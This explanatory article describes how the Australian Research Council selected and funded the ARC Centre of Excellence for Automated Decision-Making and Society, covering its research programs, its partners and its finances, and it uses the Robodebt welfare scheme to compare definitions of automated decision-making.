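# Founding and funding of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society

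## How the Australian Research Council chose the Centre

ADM+S, in full the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, has its base at RMIT University in Melbourne. It studies automated decision-making (ADM), the use of computer systems to make decisions or to shape decisions that people make. According to RMIT University's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, its researchers come from the humanities, the social sciences and technology, and its director is Julian Thomas, a professor of media and communication. The Australian Research Council (ARC), a government agency, funded the Centre's creation with a grant.

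### The scheme

The Australian Research Council (ARC) awards competitive research grants, mainly to universities. Many of these fund one project or one researcher, but the Centres of Excellence scheme funds fixed-term collaborations between several institutions on a shared research programme. In *ARC Centres of Excellence*, the council says the scheme's aims include work on large-scale problems, training for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and contact with governments, industry and the non-profit sector.

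In *The Evolution of ARC Centres of Excellence (CoEs)*, Cram (2024) recalls from his time as an executive director of the agency that the scheme began in 2003, when its yearly budget was on its way to doubling. The early centres ran for five years. In Education Australia's undated *ARC Centres of Excellence consultation paper*, the ARC proposed extending this to seven years and paying each centre between $1 million and $4 million a year. By June 2023, each centre could receive $1 million to $5 million a year for up to seven years, according to the Australian Research Council's fact sheet *ARC Centres of Excellence* (2023). The higher limit probably applied in the Centre's round too, because five of the nine awards came to exactly $35 million, or seven years at $5 million.

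The ARC makes these grants to organisations, not to individual researchers or teams. Thomas led the bid, but RMIT was the applicant, and it holds the grant and answers to the ARC for it. The ARC calls an organisation in this role the administering organisation. All 23 organisations that entered the Centre's round in that role were universities. Companies, charities, public agencies and foreign universities took part as partners in a university's bid.

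Recent rounds have come every three years, for centres starting in 2017, 2020, 2023 and 2026. There may not be another. Macquarie University tells its researchers that the ARC has paused the scheme until it finishes reviewing its grants policy, and that no further rounds will follow.

The education minister approves separate rules for each round under the Australian Research Council Act 2001. Christopher Pyne signed the Australian Research Council's *Funding Rules for schemes under the Linkage Program for the year 2017* (2015), which cover the arm of ARC funding for research collaborations, about a year and a half before the funding year began. Alan Tudge signed the Australian Research Council's *Linkage Program Grant Guidelines* (2021) about as far ahead, for centres starting in 2023. The guidelines for the Centre's own round are dated 18 June 2018 in the Federal Register of Legislation's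 *Linkage Program* (2018). The date is slightly puzzling because the ARC had already been taking first-stage applications for almost four weeks.

"The 2020 round" is also a misleading name, because 2020 is when the ARC meant the funding to start. Teams applied in 2018, and the government announced the winners in 2019.

### Two stages of judging

Teams first had to submit an expression of interest (EOI), a short application that the Australian Research Council (ARC) uses to decide whom to invite to apply in full. The ARC accepted EOIs from 23 May to 4 July 2018 and full applications from 10 October to 19 December 2018. The ARC's *Selection Report* on the round gives the fullest account of what happened to these applications.

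Independent assessors first wrote 258 reports on 93 of the EOIs, and applicants could reply to the reports. A Selection Advisory Committee, which had 18 members at this stage, then read the EOIs, reports and replies, formed its own view, and drew up a shortlist of 20.

All 20 teams submitted full applications, and the ARC repeated much the same process with this smaller group. The assessors wrote 67 reports, the teams replied, and a committee now reduced to 15 members assessed the applications. This time the committee also interviewed the applicants. It then ranked the applications against each other based on the application itself, the assessors' reports, the team's response to those reports, and its performance at interview. Finally, it assessed each team's proposed budget and recommended how much to award. A separate ARC Eligibility Committee dealt with any doubts about whether an applicant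 met the rules.

The criteria changed a good deal between the two stages:

| Criterion | Weight in the EOI | Weight in the full application |
|---|---|---|
| Research program: quality and innovation | 70% | 20% |
| Investigators | 30% | 20% |
| Institutional support | none | 20% |
| Governance, leadership and mentoring | none | 20% |
| Outcomes and linkages | none | 20% |

The ARC assessed EOIs only on the idea and the people behind it. In the full application, those two criteria together counted for 40%. The other 60% covered what the universities would contribute, who would run the centre and train its junior staff, and what the work would achieve outside the university. This makes sense if a centre is seen as an organisation that has to last seven years. The 20 full applications named 599 participants, or about 30 each, and a committee can't judge from a good research plan whether 30 people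 at several institutions can be managed. The change also favours teams with committed partners and a university willing to spend its own money.

Research quality still mattered. The committee had already used it to remove almost four-fifths of the original 93 bids, and those that remained presumably differed less in quality than the full field had. Some of the newer criteria, such as foreign links, may not have separated them much either. Of the 20 remaining teams, 19 had collaborators in the United States and 19 had collaborators in England. The ARC's report did not include scores for individual bids, so the criterion on which RMIT's bid did best is unknown.

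### The odds

The ARC recommended nine of the 20 full applications and reported a success rate of 45%, the same as in the 2017 round. This rate counts only shortlisted teams. Of the 93 teams that submitted an EOI, 20 (21.5%) reached the full application stage. A team deciding in May 2018 whether to enter therefore had about a one in ten chance of success (nine of 93, or 9.7%).

The ARC sorted the bids into five discipline panels. The last column below is calculated from the ARC's counts.

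| Panel | EOIs | Shortlisted | Funded | Funded as share of EOIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences and biotechnology | 24 | 4 | 2 | 8.3% |
| Engineering, information and computing sciences | 18 | 2 | 2 | 11.1% |
| Humanities and creative arts | 9 | 3 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry and earth sciences | 22 | 5 | 2 | 9.1% |
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 20 | 6 | 2 | 10.0% |
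| All panels | 93 | 20 | 9 | 9.7% |

A third of the humanities EOIs reached the shortlist, against a ninth of those in engineering and computing. But both shortlisted engineering bids won, while only one of the three humanities bids did, and the panels' overall success rates were within three percentage points of one another. The numbers are too small to read much into the remaining differences, since one more award would have doubled the humanities rate.

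RMIT submitted one expression of interest (EOI) and won a centre, giving it a 100% success rate at both stages in the ARC's tables. Five other universities (Deakin, Flinders, Griffith, James Cook and Western Sydney) also submitted one EOI each, but none was shortlisted. The University of Melbourne submitted 15, had six shortlisted and won one centre, while the University of Sydney submitted 11 and won none. The University of Queensland did best, with three centres from nine EOIs.

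### The minister's decision and the announcement

The committee could only make recommendations to the education minister, then Dan Tehan, who made the decision. In 2018 and 2019, Australian researchers had reason to think that the minister's approval was more than a formality. Tehan's predecessor, Simon Birmingham, had vetoed 11 humanities grants, and when this came out the government introduced a "national interest test", a short plain-English statement of what a project would do for the country. The ARC's chief executive was to assess each statement and advise the minister, who could use the test in making his decision. LabOnline's *$380m ARC funding announced* reported that the test would cover "all future rounds". The centres round had opened in May 2018, before the test was introduced, so on that wording the test did not apply to it, and the ARC's criteria for the round include no such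 test.

There is no sign that Tehan altered the list. The committee recommended nine centres and nine received funding. In November 2019 the ARC told a reporter that Tehan had approved all its recommendations to date, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Dreadful uncertainty’ plagues Australian researchers* (2019).

Tehan announced the nine centres over about two months. According to the Australian Research Council's list of dates, the first, for dark matter physics, became public on 28 August 2019 and the last two on 25 October. The Centre was the sixth, on 9 October, almost ten months after full applications closed. Tehan announced it jointly with the industry minister, Karen Andrews. Their announcement, *Improving automated decision making*, named RMIT as the base and Thomas as the leader, and put the grant at $31.8 million. In it, Tehan defined automated decision-making as a process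 in which "machines make decisions without human involvement". This is narrower than the usual sense, which includes systems that only advise or steer a person.

Observers at the time attributed the slow release to publicity. Campus Morning Mail's *The new ARC research centres* remarked drily that the government had spread the news out "to maximise awareness of government funding". Times Higher Education described piecemeal announcement as standard practice for Australian governments of any party, and quoted an anonymous researcher on how this hurts people who do not know whether they will have a job in the new year. Neither account records how long the centre recommendations waited with the minister. In 2019 a Senate committee obtained the dates for another ARC scheme, the Future Fellowships. The ARC sent its recommendations on 28 June and Tehan disclosed the results on 17 October, 16 weeks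 later. If the centre recommendations waited about as long, much of the ten months was not spent judging the bids.

The federal government's public register of grants lists an approval date of 29 November 2019 and a publication date of 5 December for the Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019). Taken literally, the approval date would mean that two ministers announced the grant seven weeks before it was approved.

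Three of the other eight centres have the same approval date as RMIT's grant. One is the dark matter centre, whose register entry, the Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Dark Matter Particle Physics* (2019), gives an approval date three months after the public announcement. The other two are a centre on children and families and one on children's digital lives. Ministers had announced the awards on different days, so the shared date looks like an administrative step taken for several grants at once, after the real decisions, but this is a guess because the register entries don't explain it. The ARC's chief executive, Sue Thomas (2019), wrote of nine funded centres in *ARChway October 2019*, so she was treating the matter as settled by the end of October. The Australian Research Council's *Minchin Motion*, which lists awards announced between September 2019 and February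 2020, counts only eight centres. It leaves out the dark matter centre, which was announced in August, even though its November "approval" fell within that period. The more useful date for when RMIT won is therefore 9 October 2019.

### How the ARC classified the award

The ARC has not matched centres to panels by name, but its tables make it fairly safe to infer that the Centre was the one successful bid in the humanities and creative arts panel. The ARC also sorted the same applications by field of research, and the only application under "Language, Communication and Culture" received $31,783,576, exactly RMIT's award. The other approved applications fit other panels. The two in biology fit the biology panel, the four in physics, chemistry, engineering and technology fit the two panels for those subjects, and the centres on education and on human society fit the social science panel.

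This inference is not certain. The humanities panel had three full applications, but only two of the 20 (the Centre's and one in philosophy and religious studies) were in obviously humanistic fields, so the panel must also have had at least one bid from a social science field. Its winner could therefore have been one of the other two centres, with social scientists judging RMIT's bid, though this is unlikely.

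The ARC's grants register lists the Centre under "Humanities, Arts and Social Sciences (HASS) Research", along with the two centres on children. Campus Morning Mail quoted the association of university deans in those disciplines as celebrating two centres "classified as primarily HASS", but the register has at least three. The association may have left out the Centre because it combines computing with social research, although it did not name the two it counted.

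Applicants could tie a bid to one of the government's Science and Research Priorities. The total funding approved under "Health" was $31,783,576, exactly the amount awarded to ADM+S. The ARC's records therefore list ADM+S as the round's only funded health project, although it studies automated decisions and was led by a media scholar. According to the text of the ARC's report, every application chose a priority, but the report's own table lists five of the 20 as "unspecified". The two centres on children were among those five, since their awards add up exactly to the funding in the unspecified row. ADM+S was thus the only one of the three centres registered under humanities and social sciences to claim a national priority.

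The success rates give little support to the idea that claiming a priority helped, though the choice of health may have been partly tactical. Seven of the 15 bids with a priority won, as did two of the five without one. The health label also does not measure how much of the Centre's work or money was to go to health, because the ARC counted each award once, under a single heading, and the bid covered health, news and media, transport, and social services. Transport was also a listed priority, and the team could presumably have chosen it instead. The priorities that appear in the ARC's table include none for media or social services, the areas closest to the field under which the ARC filed the bid.

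## What the bid promised to study and deliver

The closest thing to a public version of RMIT's bid is the five-sentence purpose statement in the federal grants register. In it, the Australian Research Council says the Centre aims to produce the knowledge and strategies needed for "responsible, ethical, and inclusive" ADM. The Centre would also develop "world-leading" policy and practice, inform public debate, and train researchers and practitioners. The expected benefits were "reduced risks and improved outcomes" in four priority domains: news and media, transport, social services, and health.

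Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Training is the easiest, because the Centre can count the doctoral students who finish. Reduced risk in health care is much harder to check, because the statement gives no starting level of risk, target or date, and hospitals, regulators and software firms would also affect the result. ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025* separates the Centre's outputs, such as policy briefs, open-source software and lesson plans, from the eventual benefits, which include smaller inequalities for disadvantaged groups. The Centre controls the outputs, but the benefits depend on governments and companies using them.

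The purpose statement describes ADM as applying "new technologies from machine learning to blockchains". Machine learning is software that works out its own rules from examples. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, and on some blockchains a program can pay out money automatically once certain conditions are met. These aren't really two ends of a scale, and an organisation can automate a decision without either by using an ordinary program that applies a fixed rule. Thomas's own description, in ADM+S's *Overview*, is wider, covering computers that "process data, make predictions, apply rules, choose actions and determine outcomes".

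The statement also warns of "serious failures" without naming any. On its home page, ADM+S gives two examples: data discrimination against disadvantaged communities, and disinformation spread for political or commercial ends.

### Objectives, programs and domains

The Centre's four objectives are to build an "integrated understanding" of ADM, develop policy and practice for governments, industry and non-profits, improve public understanding and debate, and train researchers and practitioners. According to the 2025 annual report, submissions to major inquiries, seats on advisory committees, and partners adopting the Centre's research would count as progress on policy. For public debate, the Centre wants people to take part in developing automated systems as well as hear about them.

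The Centre divides its research into four programs, each covering one ingredient of an automated system. A diagram on its website lists four kinds of "new models" that the research should produce, which correspond to the four programs.

| Program | What it studies | New models for |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How people and organisations imagine, collect, order, store and use data in automated systems | Data practice and policy |
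| Machines | How values such as explanation, fairness and accountability should work in a system's design | Ethical design |
| Institutions | Law and regulation, courts, markets, contracts and technical standards | Sustainable governance |
| People | How people make, run and reinvent automated systems, and how inequality shapes the design and use of them | Public engagement, co-design and trust |

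Much of this work falls outside computer science. The diagram names 11 disciplines, including law, economics, ethics, sociology and anthropology. According to ADM+S, the programs would together produce "the first comprehensive account" of how ADM develops, spreads, performs and affects society. That is a large claim, and "comprehensive" is vague enough that it would be hard to show the Centre had failed.

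The four priority domains, which the Centre calls focus areas, cut across the programs and supply many of their cases. For example, UNSW Sydney (2019) announced that Deborah Lupton would lead both the People program and the health area, and study how patients and health-care providers understand ADM and fit it into their everyday lives. Wolfgang Schulz, who directs a media research institute in Germany, would work across the Institutions program and the news and media area. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Cooperation with the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, he planned to examine how governments and other bodies use ADM and how the law can regulate them, and to track new rules for the media and their effect on the industry.

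The Centre says it chose these domains because organisations in them already use decision-making technologies widely, because they fit national research priorities, and because governments and communities have long pooled resources there to manage major social risks. The fit with national priorities is clearer for health and transport than for the other two domains, which had no listed priority of their own. Welfare and public health systems exist to protect people from social risks, so an untested decision system there can cause the kind of harm they are supposed to prevent.

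### Two definitions, tested on Robodebt

The minister and the Centre meant slightly different things by automated decision-making. Tehan meant machines deciding without human involvement, but his examples in the announcement he made with Andrews fit this definition badly. One was algorithms "used to make medical diagnosis", whose output a doctor usually reads before anyone acts on it.

ADM+S regards automated systems as "not purely technological" because they also include the data that the machines use, the institutions that set the rules, and the people who design the systems, use them or live with the results. On this view, an automated decision results from interactions between these parts and the machines. *2020 Annual Report Published* (Dela Cruz, 2021) quotes Deena Shiff, who chairs the Centre's advisory board, on the "complex interactions between data, machines, institutions, and people".

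When UNSW Sydney announced its part in the Centre, it cited Robodebt as an example of automated decision-making. Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The government was still running it at the time of the announcement.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records generally showed income over a longer period, often a full year. The system spread that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. If they couldn't, the system could calculate a debt using the average as their real income.

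Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the tax record showed only the annual total, the system would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, even though they had truthfully declared none.

Tehan's definition points to an important change in how the government used data matching. In InnovationAus' *New project aims to prevent the next robodebt*, an advocate named Ho said that the government had matched data for decades, but only to choose people for further investigation. Staff then checked whether those people had been overpaid. Under Robodebt, the department relied on the system instead.

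But the definition leaves out most of why the scheme went wrong. Officials chose to use averages, and the government chose to make people disprove the resulting debts. Taken literally, "without human involvement" might even exclude Robodebt. Anton van den Hengel, who directed an AI research centre in Adelaide, came close to this position after a Royal Commission (a formal public inquiry) reported on the scheme. *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) reports that he said no AI was involved, "just ordinary human decision-making applied at scale".

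He was right that a fixed averaging rule isn't AI, but it could still be automated decision-making (ADM). Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, treated it as a simple case of ADM and argued that even simple systems carry the biases of the people, systems and policies behind them. The Centre's view is similar and accounts for Robodebt fairly well. The data were too coarse for the question, the machine did a division that couldn't answer it, the institution pursued debts without a proper legal basis, and the people affected had to find old payslips.

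The government's later response also dealt largely with institutions. Brookes reported in *Robodebt ruins* that the government had set aside more than $10 million to create a legal framework for automated decisions and revive a watchdog that an earlier government had abolished. The framework was expected to cover rights of review, better disclosure and independent scrutiny.

The Centre's definition has a weakness, because it fits the older data-matching just as well. That process also combined data, machines, institutions and people, so the definition alone can't show when staff stopped checking. This is probably acceptable for a research centre, because a narrower definition would exclude many of the causes it needs to study. A law that has to specify which decisions need a human check would need a definition closer to Tehan's.

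### What "responsible, ethical and inclusive" means

The purpose statement does not define these three words. ADM+S defines each in a single line in its 2025 annual report, though the bid may have defined them differently.

Responsible decision-making is "informed and alive to its social consequences". An outsider would struggle to test this directly, because it describes what the people behind a system know and care about. They could look for indirect signs, such as a published pre-launch assessment of likely harms, or changes made after complaints. But the definition doesn't specify how much of this is enough, and an organisation could publish a careful assessment and then ignore it.

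"Ethical" is easier to check. It means that "clearly defined rules and principles" govern the decision, so an outsider could ask to see the rules and compare them with what the system does. But a clear rule can still be unjust, as Robodebt's averaging rule was. One could argue that Robodebt fails the definition anyway because it broke the law, which was also a clearly defined rule, but that argument doesn't apply to a system that follows a bad law.

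Under the third definition, inclusive decision-making "engages the public and delivers broad social benefits". Anyone can find out whether an agency consulted the people its system would affect, although a token consultation might count as engagement. Measuring the benefits would require data that usually only the operator has, and some agreement on what "broad" means. A system that helped most people slightly but badly harmed a small group could arguably count as inclusive. This matters in social services, where the people most exposed to a bad system are often a disadvantaged minority.

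An auditor therefore could not apply any of the three as a standard as written. They work better as a statement of what the researchers care about, and the Centre calls them its values. The purpose statement leaves the harder job of turning them into tests for particular systems to the research.

### The founding leaders

iTnews' *RMIT to host new $71.1m centre for automated decision making* described Thomas, the director, as a "media and internet researcher". The associate director, Jean Burgess, led the Digital Media Research Centre at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. QUT said the new centre would draw on that group's work on the social effects of digital communication. QUT also supplied two of the chief investigators, the scheme's term for senior researchers named on a grant.

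The table lists the leaders that the universities and the trade press named in 2019. The Monash details come from Monash University's *Monash researchers to explore automated decision-making technologies in new ARC centre*, and the Swinburne details come from PACE Today's *New ARC centre for automation to be based at RMIT*.

| Researcher | University | Field or research group | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
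| Julian Thomas | RMIT | Media and communication | Director |
| Jean Burgess | QUT | Digital media | Associate director |
| Axel Bruns | QUT | Social media | Chief investigator |
| Nicolas Suzor | QUT | Internet governance | Chief investigator |
| Mark Andrejevic | Monash | Media, film and journalism | Co-leader, Data program |
| Sarah Pink | Monash | Emerging technologies | Leader, transport area; co-leader, People program |
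| Deborah Lupton | UNSW Sydney | Social research in health | Leader, health area and People program |
| Leanne Dowse | UNSW Sydney | Disability studies | Co-leader, social services area |
| Timos Sellis | Swinburne | Data science | Co-leader of a program |
| Dan Hunter | Swinburne | Law | Co-leader of a program |

UNSW described Lupton as the leader of the People program and Monash described Pink as its co-leader, so they presumably shared the job. Only Sellis came from a technical field. He was to study how to build fairness, accountability and transparency into systems for managing, sharing and analysing data.

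This list makes the Centre look more like a media studies project than its purpose statement suggests, but it is incomplete. It includes nobody from several participating universities and only the director from RMIT, and universities naturally publicised their own people. Monash also mentioned a partnership with "leading information technology researchers" without naming them. Media researchers did hold both top posts, though, which fits the ARC's decision to classify the award under language, communication and culture.

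### The founding universities and partners

Accounts differ on how many universities joined RMIT, the host, mostly because the membership changed. In October 2019 Andrews and Tehan counted seven, or eight with RMIT, and Monash gave the same total. By the Centre's 2020 annual report there were nine, as Dela Cruz noted in May 2021.

The addition was most likely Western Sydney University, though the ministers gave only the number of universities. Nine have taken part as nodes: RMIT, QUT, Monash, Swinburne, Melbourne, Queensland, Sydney, UNSW and Western Sydney. ADM+S's *Partnerships* currently lists all of them except Western Sydney. The simplest explanation is that the other eight are the original universities, and that Western Sydney joined after the announcement and later left.

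Western Sydney University's project page, *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S)*, dates the work to 2020–2027 and lists Heather Horst as chief investigator, but does not give the date the university joined. If the explanation is right, it joined between October 2019 and the end of 2020. The university's own 2018 bid had not made the shortlist. Horst's group worked closely with the People program and studied how automated decision-making enters the lives of communities around the world and of "non-dominant communities" in Australia.

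The number of partner organisations stayed at 22 over the same period. The 2020 annual report divided them into eight international universities and 14 "industry partners". Those named at the founding included Google Australia, the carmaker Volvo, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and the Australian Red Cross, so "industry" covered public bodies and charities as well as companies. It still does, as the Centre's current industry partners include the Australian Council of Social Service, which campaigns against poverty, and Victoria's information commissioner.

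There is little public information on how Thomas and his colleagues devised the bid. In RMIT University's 2019 announcement, *Automated decision making research centre*, Thomas said the subject mattered because automated systems brought large benefits, but also risks to privacy, security and welfare that nobody yet understood well enough. He also hoped the research would improve responses to humanitarian emergencies, which are outside the four domains but an obvious interest of the Red Cross. He did not say who first proposed the centre, how the universities came together, or what the team considered and dropped.

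The team had probably settled on its main idea and senior members by July 2018, because the first of the competition's two stages tested only those. It may have worked out much of the governance and institutional support between then and the full application that December.

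## What the $71 million consists of

The Australian Research Council (ARC) grant is $31,783,576. According to the ARC, RMIT and its collaborators pledged another $39,344,634 over the life of the Centre. RMIT had to show what they would contribute because the ARC judged full applications partly on institutional support. The total is $71,128,210, which the trade press rounded to $71.1 million.

The ARC's grant makes up only 45% of the $71 million. The participating universities, including RMIT, and the partner organisations promised the rest, probably mostly in kind rather than in money. But when the ARC formally launched the Centre in December 2021, Dela Cruz (2021), in *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence*, described the ARC's support as "grants of up to $71 million over 7 years".

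### Cash and in-kind support

An in-kind contribution is staff time, data or facilities that an organisation provides and records at a dollar value. ADM+S explains in its 2025 annual report that its in-kind support is mainly a share of the salaries and on-costs of academics who work for the Centre. On-costs are what an employer pays on top of wages, such as pension contributions. For example, if a professor costs her university $250,000 a year and spends a fifth of her time on Centre research, the university records a contribution of $50,000. It pays her the same as before, and the Centre receives no money.

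Her work helps the Centre, which would otherwise have to hire someone to do it, but the Centre can't use her time to fund a doctoral scholarship or a field trip. The university would probably have employed her anyway, so the $50,000 also overstates how much extra it is spending because of the Centre. The $71 million therefore puts a dollar value on everyone's contributions, and the budget the Centre can spend is a good deal smaller.

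The ARC's report on the round does not divide the Centre's pledges into cash and in-kind support, but it does so for the partner organisations of all nine winning centres taken together. They pledged $151.2 million, of which only $11.5 million (8%) was cash. Foreign universities were the largest group, with $59.8 million, and just $252,000 of that was cash. This matters for ADM+S because eight of its 22 founding partners were foreign universities. (The ARC's text puts the partners' share of all pledges at 40%, but its own totals make it 34%.)

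A different figure for the grant itself, $34,961,933.60, has also caused some confusion. It comes from the Australian Research Council's *Grant Award View* (2021), a register entry from July 2021. The main entry, the Australian Research Council's *Grant Award View* (2019), shows the original award of $31,783,576. The later figure is exactly 10% higher, which matches the rate of Australia's goods and services tax (GST). The ARC did not give the Centre another $3.2 million, but anyone comparing the entries could easily conclude that it had, because both label the value "GST inclusive where applicable". An organisation that collects GST on a grant normally owes it to the tax office, so the larger figure would not give the Centre any more to spend.

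### The other eight centres

The Centre received the smallest of the nine ARC awards. The table lists each award and the pledges to that centre. The ARC published pledges by university and by field of research, so the figures for the University of Queensland's three centres come from combining the two lists. The last column is calculated.

| Centre | ARC award | Pledges | Pledged per ARC dollar |
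|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | $35,000,000 | $90,389,437 | $2.58 |
| Plant success | $35,000,000 | $75,251,076 | $2.15 |
| Synthetic biology | $35,000,000 | $61,062,693 | $1.74 |
| Peptides and proteins | $35,000,000 | $53,997,836 | $1.54 |
| ADM+S | $31,783,576 | $39,344,634 | $1.24 |
| Children and families | $32,137,007 | $33,038,327 | $1.03 |
| Meta-optical systems | $34,935,113 | $35,402,574 | $1.01 |
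| Digital child | $34,934,591 | $32,239,197 | $0.92 |
| Minerals | $35,000,000 | $27,918,595 | $0.80 |
| All nine | $308,790,287 | $448,644,369 | $1.45 |

The Centre's award was $3.2 million below the $35 million that five others received. RMIT may have asked for less, or the selection committee may have trimmed its budget. The lower cost of doing research without laboratories does not alone seem to explain the difference. The second-smallest award also went to a social research centre, on children and families, but the one on children's digital lives came within $66,000 of the top figure.

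Pledges to ADM+S look weak against the average of $1.45 per ARC dollar, but four centres in physics, biology and chemistry pull that average up, and ADM+S ranks fifth of the nine centres. It attracted more per ARC dollar than either of the other two centres in the humanities and social sciences. A high ratio was not a condition of winning, since the minerals centre won the full $35 million with only 80 cents pledged per ARC dollar. Because so much of this support is in kind, the ratios may partly reflect how generously each organisation values its staff and equipment.

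### What arrives in a year

The Centre's financial statements give a better idea of its funding than the pledges do. The 2023 figures come from ADM+S's *Annual Report 2023*, and the 2025 figures come from the 2025 annual report.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC grant | $5,410,180 | $5,484,928 |
| Cash from universities | $1,334,370 | $1,156,258 |
| Cash from partner organisations | $640,000 | $640,000 |
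| **Total cash income** | **$7,384,550** | **$7,281,186** |
| In-kind support from universities | $4,045,616 | $4,586,005 |
| In-kind support from partner organisations | $804,344 | $660,239 |
| **Total spending** | **$7,258,728** | **$7,743,206** |

In 2025 the universities and partners gave about $1.80 million in cash and $5.25 million in kind, so roughly three quarters of their support was in kind, compared with 71% in 2023. The ARC supplied about three quarters of the cash in both years. If the $39.3 million originally pledged had the same mix as the 2025 contributions, about $10 million of it would be cash. Together with the ARC's grant, that would give the Centre about $42 million to spend over seven years, before any adjustment for rising costs.

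The universities and partners seem to be keeping their promises. Their pledges average $5.6 million a year over seven years, and they gave $6.8 million in 2023 and $7.0 million in 2025. These figures are not conclusive, because wages have risen since 2018, so the same day of a professor's time is now valued at a higher dollar amount, and the partners' cash may include money they promised only after the bid.

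Universities provided over four fifths of this support in 2025, and the partner organisations less than a fifth. The Centre had 21 partner organisations in 2023 and 20 in 2025, and by 2025 it listed Volvo, a founding partner, as a "collaborating organisation" instead.

### Why the ARC pays more than a seventh each year

Split evenly, the ARC's award would be $4.54 million a year. The Centre received 19% more than that in 2023 and 21% more in 2025.

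The main reason is indexation, a yearly adjustment that the Australian Research Council (ARC) makes to its grants as costs rise. The ARC's *Grant Payments* lists a factor for each year, such as 1.382859 for 2019 and 1.679480 for 2025. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.2145, so a payment fixed in 2019 prices would be 21.45% higher by 2025. This turns $4.54 million into $5.51 million, less than 1% above what the Centre received that year. Using 2019 as the base year is an assumption, but using 2020 gives $5.42 million, which is also close.

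The accounts of another ARC centre support this explanation. Exciton Science, which studies how materials handle the energy of light, received $4,950,089 from the ARC in 2021 and forecast $4,994,641 for 2022, according to its *Financial Statement*. The 0.9% increase matches the rise in the ARC's factor between those two years.

Indexation does not fully explain the 2023 payment. The same calculation gives $4.91 million, half a million dollars less than the Centre received. The ARC's payment schedule can't explain the gap either, because it only divides a year's money into instalments. In 2025, for instance, the ARC planned to pay 80% by the end of June and the rest later in the year.

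It is more likely that the ARC did not originally split the award evenly. Without indexation, the 2023 payment was almost exactly $5.0 million, the scheme's yearly maximum, and the 2025 payment was about $4.5 million. The budget may have peaked in the middle years because the centre needed time to recruit, but this is a guess.

If the ARC indexes every payment, the Centre will receive more than the $31.8 million in the headlines. Seven equal instalments from 2020 to 2026 would total about $35.3 million, even with no further increase after 2025. This total is close to the tax-inclusive figure in the register only by coincidence.

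### What the money buys

ADM+S spent $7.74 million in 2025, of which $5.57 million, or 72%, went on salaries. It spent another 10% on travel, slightly more than half of it for fieldwork, and 9% on scholarships. Professional services, mainly payments to research partners in remote Indigenous communities, made up 4%. The remaining 5% went on other expenses, including software, data storage, training and consumable materials. The Centre bought no capital items.

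This pattern is less peculiar to social research than one might expect. Exciton Science also spent 72% of its money on salaries in 2021, despite paying more than $600,000 for equipment and laboratory consumables. (The pandemic had cut its travel bill to almost nothing.)

ADM+S's salary bill rose by 12% between 2023 and 2025, while the ARC's payment rose by just over 1%. Over the same period, the number of postdoctoral researchers working on Centre projects fell from 41 to 34. In 2025 the Centre spent $462,000 more than it received. It covered the difference with money left from earlier years, having added about $1.6 million to its balance in 2024.

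The scholarship budget supports only some of the Centre's doctoral students. In 2023 ADM+S supervised 96 of them but had only 25 active scholarships of its own. Other sources, presumably the universities and government scholarship schemes, must have supported most of the rest.

### Research income from other sources

ADM+S also reports that its staff secured $30,633,119 in "additional research income" between 2020 and 2025. This amount is close to the ARC's founding grant, so the two are easy to confuse. The additional income is for other projects that Centre researchers proposed and won after the Centre began. It is not part of the $71 million, and the Centre leaves it out of its official financial statement.

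By the Centre's count, its researchers won $4.7 million in 2023, including $2.6 million in the ARC's Discovery grants, which fund individual projects. More than half of the year's "additional" income came from the same agency that pays for the Centre. The total is conservative in that it leaves out some of the largest awards, such as Sarah Pink's $3 million Laureate Fellowship, because a single researcher had won them. But several of the winners were already senior researchers with a record of winning grants, and some of them would surely have won money without the Centre.

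ADM+S treats this income as a measure of its performance. Its target was $1.5 million in 2023 and $2 million in 2025, when staff secured $3.5 million.

ADM+S's *2024 Annual Report released* (August 2025) announced a third sum, $14.4 million of "new investment", and named two of the projects it would support. One is a national study of Indigenous digital inclusion, meaning people's ability to get online, afford it and use what they find there, funded by the federal department responsible for communications. The other is the Australian Internet Observatory, a research facility that will make the Centre's tools for studying online platforms available to other researchers. The Australian Research Data Commons and the federal government's research infrastructure scheme are backing it.

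The $30.6 million probably includes the $14.4 million. Subtracting the $14.4 million and the amounts for 2023 and 2025 from the $30.6 million leaves about $8 million for the Centre's first three years, which is plausible. Adding the two figures, or adding either to the $71 million, could count some money twice or mix founding support with later grants.

### Telstra and Google

Two of the Centre's partners are companies whose business overlaps with its research. One is Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, which pays for Mapping the Digital Gap, a project on internet access in remote Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. *About The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, published by ACCAN, a consumer group for phone and internet users, describes it as a four-year project with 10 to 12 communities. People in such communities often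 have very limited services and pay a lot for them relative to their income.

Telstra included the project in its 2022 to 2025 plan for reconciliation with Indigenous Australians (Campbell, 2022, *ADM+S and Telstra’s 2022-2025 Reconciliation Action Plan*). The company has since agreed to support four more years of work, with research at new sites from 2025 to 2028, so the project should outlast the ARC grant.

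Telstra could gain or lose from the project's results. Evidence that remote communities have poor or expensive connections might embarrass a company that sells them, but it might also help to justify public spending on networks, some of which could go to Telstra. ADM+S says that the project has already "helped make the case" for new public and commercial investment in these communities. That investment may be excellent for residents, but a telecommunications company could also profit from it.

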